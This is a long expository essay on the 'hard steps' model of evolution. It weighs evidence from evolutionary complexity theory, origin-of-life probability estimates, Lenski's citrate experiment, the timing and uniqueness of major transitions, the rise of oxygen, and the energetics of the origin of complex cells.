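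Wilke seems right that the theorems can't show whether real genes face exponential searches. But the paper does allow for some selection outside the target, which is a useful correction to Wilf and Ewens, who assume that a correct letter is never lost. With a two-letter alphabet, a population under weak selection stops making progress when the share of wrong letters falls to 1/(1 + e^β), where β is the strength of selection for each correct letter. With β = 1 that share is 27 per cent, so a target that tolerates 30 per cent wrong letters is quick to find, while one that tolerates only 20 per cent still takes exponentially long. Rewarding each step therefore doesn't help if the reward is too small to outweigh the mutations that undo earlier steps.

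Artem Kaznatcheev found a different obstacle in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019). In his hard cases every step raises fitness, but the number of steps is astronomical. This can happen when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, so that a change that helps now has to be reversed later. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares this to turning a mountain into a maze. On the hardest fitness landscapes, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation improves, in polynomial time. A student project, *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), set out to build a simulator to test this on easy and hard landscapes.

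Kaznatcheev's result depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. If the conjecture is true, no general method, with or without foresight, can quickly find the peaks of these landscapes, which makes them one of the few clear cases of intrinsic complexity. But the proof is about the worst cases, and about reaching a peak. A population that never reaches one can keep improving indefinitely, and may acquire every organ it needs along the way. Kaznatcheev leaves open how common hard landscapes are in nature.

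### The first self-copying molecule

If no intermediate form brings any advantage, a complex design can arise only by luck, and steps that require a complex design become hard to distinguish from steps that require a chance event. The remaining difference is how much has to be right by chance. Two microbes that merge already have nearly everything the combined organism needs, whereas a 20-letter sequence found by luck needs all 20 letters to be right.

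The origin of life may include a step of this kind. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, one of which is that offspring resemble their parents. Before anything could copy itself, that condition was not met, so selection in the ordinary sense could not preserve partial successes.

On the RNA-world hypothesis, the first self-copying thing was a strand of RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, by the astronomer Tomonori Totani (2020), calculates how long a strand could form by chance. By his estimate, a strand must be longer than roughly 40 to 100 units before it can be expected to copy itself. One molecule of every possible 40-unit strand would weigh only about 26 kilograms, but one of every 100-unit strand would outweigh 40 million Suns. Long strands are also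 unlikely to form if, as Totani assumed, they grow by adding single units at random. On that assumption, a planet like Earth can expect a self-copying strand to arise by chance only if about 20 units are enough.

Totani's explanation relies on the size of the universe. If the cosmological theory of inflation is right, the whole universe probably has more than 10^100 stars like the Sun, vastly more than the part astronomers can see contains. Life could then arise somewhere by pure luck, and the observation selection effect would explain why we find ourselves there. He adds that finding extraterrestrial life with an independent origin would be evidence against this account and for some unknown mechanism that builds long strands faster.

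In *The cosmological model of eternal inflation and the transition from chance to biological evolution in the history of life* (2007), the biologist Eugene Koonin made a similar argument about a later and more demanding stage. Assuming a deliberately generous rate of RNA synthesis, he allowed that a copying molecule of about 100 units might arise by chance somewhere in the observable universe. But he estimated that a minimal system that both copies RNA and translates it into proteins would need at least 1,800 units, and that the odds of one arising by chance in the observable universe were less than 1 in 10^1018. He assumed the whole system had to arise at once because he found no convincing account of how it could have arisen in stages.

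These figures depend on the assumption that one particular sequence had to appear, complete, from a random mixture. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

- Many sequences may do the job. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment in which David Bartel and Jack Szostak found new ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up a reaction, in a pool of about 10^15 random strands. These strands were more than 200 units long, and 4^200 is about 10^120, so if only one sequence had worked they would never have found it. (The new ribozymes joined pieces of RNA together and did not copy themselves. Chatterjee and colleagues also doubt that abundance can be a general answer for long sequences.)
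- A crude form of copying may have come first. Single units can line up along an existing strand and link together without any enzyme, though slowly and with many errors. If this went on in early ponds, strands that lasted longer or copied more easily would already have become more common, and selection would have had something to work on before any strand could copy itself.
- The mixture may not have been random. Mineral surfaces, or repeated wetting and drying, may have favoured long strands, and Totani's limit of 20 units would then be too low.

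Assembling a strand from shorter pieces, often proposed as another way round the problem, helps only if the right pieces become common first. That requires the pieces to have some advantage of their own. There are only about 1.1 trillion possible strands of 20 units, and one of each would weigh around ten billionths of a gram. But joining them at random produces random 40-unit strands, and the number of possible 40-unit strands is unchanged.

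If even one of these objections holds, the first replicator required much less luck than the calculations suggest. How much less is unclear, because nobody knows what fraction of strands can copy themselves or how well they have to do it. The origin of life may therefore have been a hard step because of its complexity, or it may have been easy. If it was hard, the difficulty was still partly one of blind search, because early chemistry may not have rewarded strands that worked. Bartel and Szostak supplied those rewards themselves. They picked out the strands that worked, whether or not they were useful to anything, copied them with enzymes and repeated the process.

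### The citrate experiment

In one laboratory experiment, biologists could rerun a long wait for a new ability to evolve. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment began on 24 February 1988 with 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. By 2019, according to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*, they had gone through more than 70,000 generations. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every population to a fresh flask that contains a little glucose. The liquid also contains much more citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally use as food when oxygen is present. Any cell that gained the ability to eat citrate would have a large supply to itself.

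For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Then, by about generation 31,500, one of them contained cells that could. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) considers two explanations. Either the change needed an extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already had certain other mutations. Each population had already gone through billions of mutations, in a genome with only about 14 million possible single-letter changes, so a single-letter change that worked by itself would almost certainly have turned up earlier.

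Lenski's group had frozen samples of each population every 500 generations, so they could revive ancestors and let them evolve again. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. If the cause had been a rare mutation that could occur at any time, ancestors from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate-eaters. Blount and colleagues concluded that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

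In 2012 another paper from the group identified the decisive change. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to an existing switch that works in oxygen. The resulting ability to use citrate was weak, and further mutations improved it.

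In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) concluded that the rarity of the original event was an artefact of the experimental conditions. They grew *E. coli* with citrate and very little other food, and left the cultures long enough for slow growers to appear. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, and improved versions within 100. The mutations were of the same class as those in Lenski's flask.

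John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin, in a commentary in the same journal, also attributed the delay to weak, intermittent selection. In Lenski's flasks the glucose runs out within hours and the next transfer comes the following day, so a cell that can barely use citrate has little time to benefit from it. Lenski and Zachary Blount replied online that they accepted the new results but disputed the interpretation. Their replays had used ancestors from different periods under the same conditions, so conditions can't explain why the later ancestors did better.

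Both sides appear to be partly right. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides*, inserted the decisive rearrangement into bacteria from different points in the population's history. It was already slightly useful in the original strain, but in the early flasks other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers would have crowded out a cell with such a small advantage. In some later bacteria the rearrangement was harmful. It became useful again only after further mutations, by which time the competing improvements had also become smaller. The citrate-eaters could spread only when the rearrangement was useful and no competing mutation was much more useful, so the number of generations this took is weak evidence of how hard the rearrangement was to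 make.

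## What dates and single occurrences reveal about a step

Biologists can't rerun the origin of complex cells the way Lenski's group could rerun the evolution of citrate-eating bacteria by thawing frozen ancestors. For steps in the distant past, they have to rely mainly on when the step happened and how many times, and both are harder to interpret than they look.

### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

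Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, and complex cells perhaps two billion years after that. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) showed that these dates do not imply that life was an easy step and complex cells a hard one, because observers exist only on planets that completed every step.

Hanson imagines a person with one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. Only about 1 attempt in 10,000 opens all five within the hour. The table compares the usual time for each lock with the average time in those successful attempts.

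| Lock | Usual average (hours) | Average in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

In successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, and the five-dial lock takes as long as the four-dial lock, although it is ten times harder. Someone who saw only these times could tell that the first two locks were easier than the others, but not how hard the hardest ones were.

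The same thing happens with evolutionary steps, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a planet needs *n* steps in a fixed order within a habitable period *T*, and that step *i* has a rate λᵢ. The probability density of a history with waits *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁*t*₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂*t*₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ*t*ₙ)

If every λ is much smaller than 1/*T*, each exponential is close to 1 however long the waits are. The density is then practically λ₁λ₂…λₙ for every possible set of dates. The chance of completing all the steps by time *T* is the same product multiplied by *T*^*n*/*n*!. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the density among planets that succeed:

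*n*! / *T*^*n*

The rates cancel, so every possible set of dates is equally likely, as if someone had thrown *n* darts at random at a line of length *T*. The darts cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each averaging *T*/(*n* + 1) in length, including the last piece, which runs from the final step to the end of the habitable period. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, each gap averages about 0.9 billion years.

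Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. The shortest of the six gaps would typically last about 150 million years and the longest about 2.2 billion, so an early date for the first step is weak evidence that the step was easy. Mills and colleagues report that life may have arisen between 200 million and 800 million years after the planet became habitable. Even if the origin of life was a hard step, it would happen within 200 million years on about 17 per cent of planets with five hard steps, and within 800 million years on more than half of them.

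Mills and colleagues also measured the gaps between their five popular candidates. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The researchers accept that this makes the hard-steps model look plausible. But dates placed at random would produce four gaps this similar at most about one time in ten, so the gaps are more even than the model would lead us to expect. This may be partly because of how writers choose candidates. Watson, for example, rules out several early transitions because a cluster of hard steps would not suit the model, and a list made this way will tend to look evenly spaced.

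The derivation uses only each step's rate, and the rate drops out. Even exact dates for every transition would therefore not distinguish a chance-event step from a complex-design step.

### How many hard steps the dates allow

Dates limit the number of hard steps, mainly through the time that remains. Climate models suggest that the Earth will stay suitable for complex life for roughly another billion years. If the habitable period is 5.5 billion years, the chance of having at least a billion years left after *n* hard steps is about 0.82^*n*. That is 37 per cent for five steps, 13 per cent for ten, about 2 per cent for twenty and 1 in 500 million for a hundred. Dates do less to distinguish between smaller numbers of steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* cites an earlier analysis whose 95 per cent confidence interval included every number up to 12.

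Dates also limit how many hard steps can fit into a short period. The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Suppose one of five hard steps first became possible at the split. The chance that a successful planet would complete this step within 6 million years is about 5 × 6 million / 5.5 billion, or 0.5 per cent. The chance of completing two hard steps in the same period is about 1 in 84,000.

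This counts strongly against the idea that human brains needed hundreds of separate lucky improvements after the split. If there had been 200 such steps, they should have been spread over the planet's whole history, and humans would typically have arrived with less than 30 million years to spare. Natural selection could probably find the improvements that enlarged human brains in a reasonable time, at least when starting from apes.

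The first objection to this argument is that the wait may have started long before the split. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and he counts the combination of traits that separates humans from their close relatives as an unlikely step. If the wait began 500 million years ago, the probability of a hard step being completed by now is about 38 per cent, which is unremarkable. So the 0.5 per cent figure applies only to a step that needed something like an ape as its starting point.

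The second is Shulman and Bostrom's caveat about quick dead ends. Suppose a lineage that takes one step towards a larger brain must take the next one soon, or it dies out or settles into a way of life from which it can't progress. Successful lineages will then show a rapid series of steps, however improbable each step was. For instance, if lineages reach a dead end after 100,000 years on average, and the next step is very unlikely in that time, the lineages that do take it will have needed no more than about 100,000 years on average. The series behaves like one hard step with a very low rate, and a hundred improbable improvements could fit into a few million years.

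*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model in a similar direction by adding catastrophes that can undo a step. Where such setbacks are common, the steps in successful histories can come quickly or in clusters, and an analysis based on even spacing would undercount them.

The limit also applies to the number of steps, not the number of parts in each. A complex-design step would count as one step in the spacing argument even if it needed fifty matched changes to arrive at once.

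### Estimating the rates from the dates

Carter argued for hard steps because of when humans appeared, which was after most of the Earth's habitable period had passed but before it ended. The time evolution takes to produce observers and the lifetime of a star depend on unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. If observers usually evolved much faster than stars aged, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If they usually needed far longer than a star's lifetime, they would evolve on very few planets, and would tend to appear late on those.

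Most later work assumed the steps were hard and tried to work out how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall, instead fixes the list of steps and uses their dates to estimate the average wait for each one.

Their Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible average waits, and updates it according to how well each wait predicts the dates. The prior gives equal weight to every power of ten between a few minutes, about the time fast bacteria take to divide, and 10^19 years. To correct for observer selection, the calculation divides the probability of the dates by the probability that a planet completes all the steps in time.

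In the main version, the Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life appears 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion and human intelligence about now. The table shows the probability that the rates are high enough to give a planet like Earth a better than 1 in 100, or better than 1 in a trillion, chance of completing the steps.

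| Steps included | Better than 1 in 100: before dates → after | Better than 1 in a trillion: before dates → after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% |

The paper concludes that intelligent life is probably extremely rare, if intelligence elsewhere needs similar steps. The dates rule out very fast rates. If complex cells took a million years to evolve on average, a wait of two billion years on Earth would be extremely unlikely. But the dates cannot rule out very slow rates, because of the result about even spacing. An average wait of 100 billion years predicts the Earth's dates just as well as one of 10^19 years.

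Much of the conclusion therefore comes from the prior. Average waits that would make a gap of a billion years or two unsurprising, say 1 to 10 billion years, span only one power of ten, while waits too long for any planet like Earth span another nine. If the longest permitted average were 40 billion years, the three-step model would put 10 per cent of the probability on planets having a better than 1 in 10 chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss this dependence, and regard such a low limit as unreasonable given how little anyone knows about the processes involved.

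Their defence of long waits uses both kinds of difficulty. They point out that if a transition needs a specific combination of *N* yes-or-no elements, its rate falls in proportion to 2^−*N*, which is a complex-design argument. They also mention that the first host cell had only a small chance of surviving with a bacterium inside it, which might be a matter of luck. Either kind would justify the same wide prior, so the calculation can't distinguish complex designs from rare accidents.

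It is less clear whether the steps on the list belong there. Mills and colleagues merge sexual reproduction with the origin of complex cells, because the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had sex. That would remove the last row of the table. They also reject the assumption, used throughout Carter's model, that a step has a constant rate once the previous one is complete. If animals could not evolve until the air contained enough oxygen, much of the time before they appeared was the time oxygen took to build up.

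Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They assumed that land vertebrates were impossible until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence was impossible until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made faster rates more probable, but over 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates that give a planet less than a 1 in a trillion chance of producing intelligence. They also argue that an alternative model has to explain why several different transitions each took hundreds of millions of years, and that chance is the simplest explanation. However, they found that their model favours fast rates under SIA, so followers of SIA will not accept the result.

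### Steps that happened only once

The number of times a step happened should be better evidence of its rate than its date is. Observers can exist only if the step happened at least once, but they don't need it to happen again, so a second independent origin would be evidence against a very low rate. If the average wait were 100 billion years, the chance of a second occurrence within 2 billion years of the first would be about 2 per cent.

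The absence of a second origin is harder to interpret. The biochemist Christian de Duve devoted a book to the question, *Singularities* (2005), and listed seven ways in which an evolutionary singularity can come about:

- Deterministic necessity: given the conditions, nothing else could have happened.
- Selective bottleneck: several versions competed, and selection left only one.
- Restrictive bottleneck: the organisms' existing structure left only one way forward.
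- Pseudo-bottleneck: several lineages existed, and all but one died out for reasons unrelated to their quality.
- Frozen accident: chance settled on one of several workable options, and later evolution came to depend on it.
- Fantastic luck: the event was extremely improbable and happened anyway.
- Intelligent design, which he included for completeness and rejected.

Only fantastic luck makes a step hard in Carter's sense, whether the luck lies in a merger or in the assembly of fifty matched parts. A step that didn't need such luck might happen on most living planets, even though it has left only one set of descendants on each.

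The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tried to find out how often innovations that seem to have evolved only once actually evolved more than once. As Live Science reported in 2006, he compared 23 innovations that biologists traditionally regard as unique, such as the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that evolved repeatedly, such as eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Most of the unique ones, though not language, are over half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones came much later. He reasoned that if unique innovations were simply improbable, they should not be concentrated in the remote past. Older innovations are more likely to look unique because there has been more time for other instances of them to disappear.

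Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, also looked at how easily a duplicate could disappear. According to Mills and colleagues, he tested this on fairly recent innovations that evolved more than once, including the labral tooth, a projection on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups that evolved such an innovation and have a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contain five species or fewer. Most duplicates of an ancient innovation may have been similarly small groups, which can die out without leaving a trace.

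Vermeij used these results to argue against the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that evolution would take an unrecognisably different course if it started again. According to *Life, the Remake*, an account from his own university, UC Davis, Vermeij thinks that photosynthesis, seeds, bones and even language are such good ideas that they would reappear in some form.

The comparison has weaknesses. The counts of 23 and 55 depend on how broadly one describes each innovation. Feathers evolved once, for example, but insulating body coverings evolved more than once. The age pattern also has another possible explanation, since an innovation that appears early and changes the whole planet will be both old and unique. Language is unique but recent, so the loss of evidence over hundreds of millions of years can't explain its uniqueness. Vermeij's argument still shows that for the oldest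 steps, a single surviving example is only weak evidence of a single origin.

An easy step can look unique in three main ways.

**Early arrivals shut out later ones.** Phototrophy, the use of light for energy, evolved twice. One version uses chlorophyll in large protein complexes, and the other uses a single small protein, a rhodopsin, that pumps protons across the cell membrane. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) asked why no third version has evolved in over three billion years. They calculated how much energy each system delivers for a given amount of light and a given amount of protein. Chlorophyll does better in dim light and rhodopsin in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight. A new system would start out crude, so one of the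 two would outcompete it at every light level.

The predicted crossover is close to the light intensity above which the rhodopsin pigment becomes unusually common in the ocean, which supports the model. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that easy innovations can look rare. But their result explains only why a third system would fail to spread, so it is consistent with hundreds of failed attempts or with none.

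**Rival lineages die out.** Plants and most algae have chloroplasts, which descend from a cyanobacterium that a eukaryote took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired photosynthetic bodies from a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised its fossils as a second origin. They also cite an estimate that life could have started at least ten times, with only one line surviving.

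In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed a test for this kind of loss. They argued that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants, so a complex trait that looks unique probably is. The test works only if descendants survive, because a lineage that dies out completely leaves no genes to examine.

**The environment permits the step only late.** If conditions allow a step only in the last few per cent of a planet's history, there has been little time for it to happen twice. But a change in the environment alone should tend to produce several origins at about the same time, because various lineages would have been ready for it. Mills and colleagues therefore combine this explanation with the other two mechanisms: either the first lineage to use the new conditions fills the niche, or the record of the others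 has disappeared.

### Oxygen, photosynthesis and the case for no hard steps

These mechanisms support Mills and colleagues' suggestion that there were no hard steps, only long waits for the Earth's surface to become suitable. Their main example is the wait for oxygen.

| Step | Oxygen needed, compared with today's air | When the air reliably had enough | Earliest clear evidence of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
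| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago | 1.67 to 1.63 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1 to 1% | disputed | about 0.6 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | 420 to 400 million years ago | last few hundred thousand years |
| Industry based on fire | about 88% | about the same time as for humans | last few centuries |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. By this measure, the air has been able to support people for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. A delay this long matters because Carter's original argument relied on the assumption that nothing had greatly delayed the arrival of observers.

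Oxygen levels give only the earliest date each step could have happened. The oldest clear fossils of complex cells come more than 500 million years after the air first contained enough oxygen for them. Humans appeared 400 million years after the air could support them, which is long enough for a hard step. Mills and colleagues list other conditions that may have mattered, including nutrients, sea temperature and plate tectonics, and say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their proposal would be stronger if someone worked out the full set of conditions for each step without relying on when it happened. Otherwise, one can always find some environmental change shortly before the step.

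The proposal by Mills and colleagues depends heavily on oxygen-producing photosynthesis, because nothing else could have put much oxygen into the air. If evolving it was a hard step, the later environmental changes were no more likely than that step. They therefore need to explain why it evolved once, and fairly late, if it was easy.

Mills and colleagues suggest that the early seas may have been too hot for cyanobacteria, which produce oxygen by photosynthesis. Some chemical and biological evidence indicates temperatures above 70°C, about the limit for cyanobacteria living today, and reconstructed ancient proteins suggest that cyanobacteria arose at about 64°C. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis might then have had to wait for the seas to cool. Many climate models, however, give temperatures between 0 and 40°C. Mills and colleagues suggest that, if those models are right, the amount of dry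 land or fresh water may have mattered instead.

Tim Lenton and Watson speculated in a 2011 book about why oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved only once. The first cyanobacteria may have outcompeted other potential oxygen producers before those had evolved working chemistry. There was also less need for other lineages to evolve it again, because every plant and alga got its photosynthesis by taking in a cyanobacterium or an alga that already had one.

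Mills and colleagues argue that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, oxygen needed only time to accumulate in the air. Within about 100,000 years, it may have overwhelmed the gases that consumed it, or the rise may have taken hundreds of millions of years, as the Earth's interior cooled and volcanoes released fewer of those gases. Mills and colleagues accept that the rise may instead have depended on unusual geology, which would make the hard steps geological rather than biological. If it required a rare geological accident, it would be a chance-event step, and organisms would not have had to find an improbable design to pass it.

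Watson (2025) still regards the change from the simpler photosynthesis, which releases no oxygen, as a good candidate for a hard step. He accepts, however, that the environment caused long delays, and adds them to Carter's model. After a step, there may be a period in which the next step cannot happen. If these forbidden periods add up to Δ, the average date of the last step becomes

(*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

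The formula follows from the darts, because taking out the forbidden periods leaves a line of length *T* − Δ with the steps again spread evenly along it, and the last one falls at Δ plus *n*/(*n* + 1) of that length. Watson takes humans to have arrived 80 per cent of the way through a habitable period of about 5.7 billion years. The best fit is then four hard steps with no delays, or between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays. The case with delays leaves one or two hard steps before humans, and he suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

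Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues about most of the facts, but they disagree about whether a bacterium with the simpler photosynthesis was likely to evolve the oxygen-producing kind within a billion years or so. Earth's record can't settle this because it contains only one success, but observations of other planets might. If there are no hard steps, most Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen in their air. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, Watson expects astronomers to find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, and almost certainly none like today's. He recommends looking for oxygen together with methane, because oxygen alone can form without life, whereas the two gases soon destroy each other unless something keeps replacing them. Finding no oxygen anywhere would suggest that some step is hard, but it wouldn't show whether that step needed a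 rare event or a complex design.

### The contrast with multicellular life

Multicellular life is an example of a step whose repeats have survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 independent origins. Even if these were spread over the whole 1.65 billion years since the oldest clear eukaryote fossils, they would average about one every 40 million years. A step with that rate is easy, so their model rules out very long waits for it. Observer selection doesn't weaken this evidence, because humans needed only one of these origins to exist.

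The answer changes if the step is described more narrowly. Most of these origins produced simple clusters or threads of cells. Complex bodies, with many kinds of specialised cell, arose in animals and in at least four other surviving groups, including land plants and some fungi. Animals differ from the rest because their cells can swallow other cells, which rigid cell walls prevent. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith thought that animal bodies were particularly difficult to evolve. They contain tens or hundreds of types of cell, nearly all of which no longer reproduce or find food for themselves.

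The step was easy if it is defined as evolving a body made of many cells, but if it is defined as evolving a body like an animal's, it happened only once, and all the doubts about single occurrences apply. Mills and colleagues suggest that animals may have filled the available niches so quickly that nothing similar could follow. Low oxygen may also have hindered the evolution of large bodies. In experiments they describe, clusters of yeast became larger both without oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. They doubt how well this applies to the ancestors of animals, which probably had beating hairs that could drive oxygen-bearing water through a colony.

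Repeated origins also show only that a step was easy from the point where the lineages began. The five complex groups are all eukaryotes, and they inherited from their common ancestor a cell with a nucleus, an internal skeleton and, in nearly all cases, mitochondria. Bacteria have formed simple colonies and threads many times, but in more than three billion years none is known to have evolved a complex body. If the complex cell was the hard part of building a body, the many origins of multicellular life don't show how hard that part was.

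## The origin of complex cells: rare merger or long search?

Eukaryotes include animals, plants, fungi, amoebas and most algae. An average single-celled eukaryote weighs about 15,000 times as much as a bacterium. It keeps its DNA in a nucleus, moves material along an internal skeleton of protein fibres, and digests food inside membrane-bound compartments. Nearly all eukaryotes also have mitochondria, small bodies that break down food to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of simpler cells called prokaryotes, sometimes have one or other of these features, but none is known to combine them.

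Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* that the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) already combined these features. The features that separate eukaryotes from prokaryotes therefore arose earlier, in lineages with no known survivors except LECA's descendants.

### The merger and its dates

Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell. They still carry a little DNA of their own, which is most closely related to that of a bacterial group called the alphaproteobacteria. Outside the mitochondria, the cell's machinery for reading genes resembles that of archaea, especially the Asgard archaea, which biologists first described in 2015 from seabed mud. Most researchers conclude that the host was an Asgard archaeon or a close relative. Some think a third partner, another bacterium,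 was also involved.

Nobody has found a fossil of the merger, so its date comes from molecular clocks. Researchers count the differences between versions of the same gene in living species and use dated fossils to convert the count into years. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) applied such a clock to 62 genes, using 18 fossil dates. Its estimates, and the range of earlier ones, are in billions of years ago.

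| Event | Kay and colleagues | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Host's lineage splits from known archaea | 3.05–2.79 | 2.90–2.09 |
| Mitochondrion's lineage splits from known bacteria | 2.37–2.13 | 2.70–0.91 |
| LECA | 1.80–1.67 | 2.39–0.95 |

The merger must have happened between the last two events. The first two dates would change if someone discovered a closer living relative of either partner.

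Biologists disagree most about what the host cell was like when it merged with the bacterium. In "mitochondria-early" accounts, the host was an ordinary small archaeon, and the merger led to the other features of complex cells. If so, most planets with life may lack complex cells because this single accident between two simple cells never happened there. In "mitochondria-late" accounts, the host already had an internal skeleton, compartments and perhaps a nucleus. In that case, much of the complex cell arose without the merger, and its origin needs another explanation.

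### Energy per gene

*The energetics of genome complexity* (Lane and Martin, 2010) gave the best-known argument that the merger had to come first. A growing microbe spends about 2 per cent of its energy on copying DNA and about 75 per cent on making proteins. Extra DNA therefore takes fairly little energy, but extra genes take a lot if the cell uses them. Lane and Martin used published measurements to compare the energy available per gene in 55 bacteria and 12 single-celled eukaryotes.

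| | Average bacterium | Average single-celled eukaryote |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (trillionths of a gram) | 2.6 | 40,100 |
| Power per gram (watts) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Power per cell (picowatts) | 0.49 | 2,286 |
| Number of genes | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Power per gene (femtowatts) | 0.1 | 115 |

(A picowatt is a trillionth of a watt, and a femtowatt is a thousandth of a picowatt.)

On these averages, a eukaryote has about 1,200 times as much power per gene as a bacterium. If the bacterium had 20,000 genes and stayed the same size, the ratio would rise to about 4,600. Lane and Martin then imagine enlarging the bacterium to the size of the eukaryote, increasing its radius from 1 micrometre to 50. Bacteria make ATP across their outer membrane, and a sphere with 50 times the radius has one-fiftieth as much surface per unit of volume. This raises the ratio to about 230,000, the source of their claim that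 mitochondria allowed a 200,000-fold expansion in the number of genes a cell could support.

The last multiplication assumes that each patch of membrane needs its own full set of genes. The enlarged bacterium has less surface per unit of volume, but 2,500 times more surface in total. If its power grew in proportion to its surface, it would produce about 1,200 picowatts, or 60 femtowatts for each of its 20,000 genes, which is half of what the eukaryote has. The shortfall is huge only if the assumption holds, because the bacterium must then divide its power among 2,500 genomes and also fill a volume 125,000 times larger with protein.

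Lane and Martin do have a reason for assuming this. The membrane where a cell makes ATP carries a voltage of 150 to 200 millivolts across about 5 nanometres, a field as strong as that in a lightning bolt. If the voltage fails, the cell can die. John Allen hypothesises that the genes for some of the membrane's proteins have to sit close by so that the cell can adjust each patch quickly. Giant bacteria fit this hypothesis well. *Epulopiscium*, which lives in the guts of fish and grows to 0.6 millimetres, keeps up to 600,000 copies of its whole genome spread along its outer membrane. Lane and Martin estimate that 200,000 copies contain 760 billion letters of DNA. A eukaryote of similar size would need only about 6 billion letters for the same number of mitochondrial genomes, because mitochondria have kept genes for some of the membrane's proteins but lost nearly all their others.

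A bacterium could in principle evolve its own small, specialised sets of membrane genes. Lane and Martin think it doesn't because it would need many copies of them, and a way of placing them along the membrane, before it gained anything. A bacterium living inside another cell already has its own membrane and genes, and can lose the surplus genes gradually. Lane and Martin conclude that the merger came before the roughly 3,000 new gene families found in eukaryotes, and that the host was a simple prokaryote.

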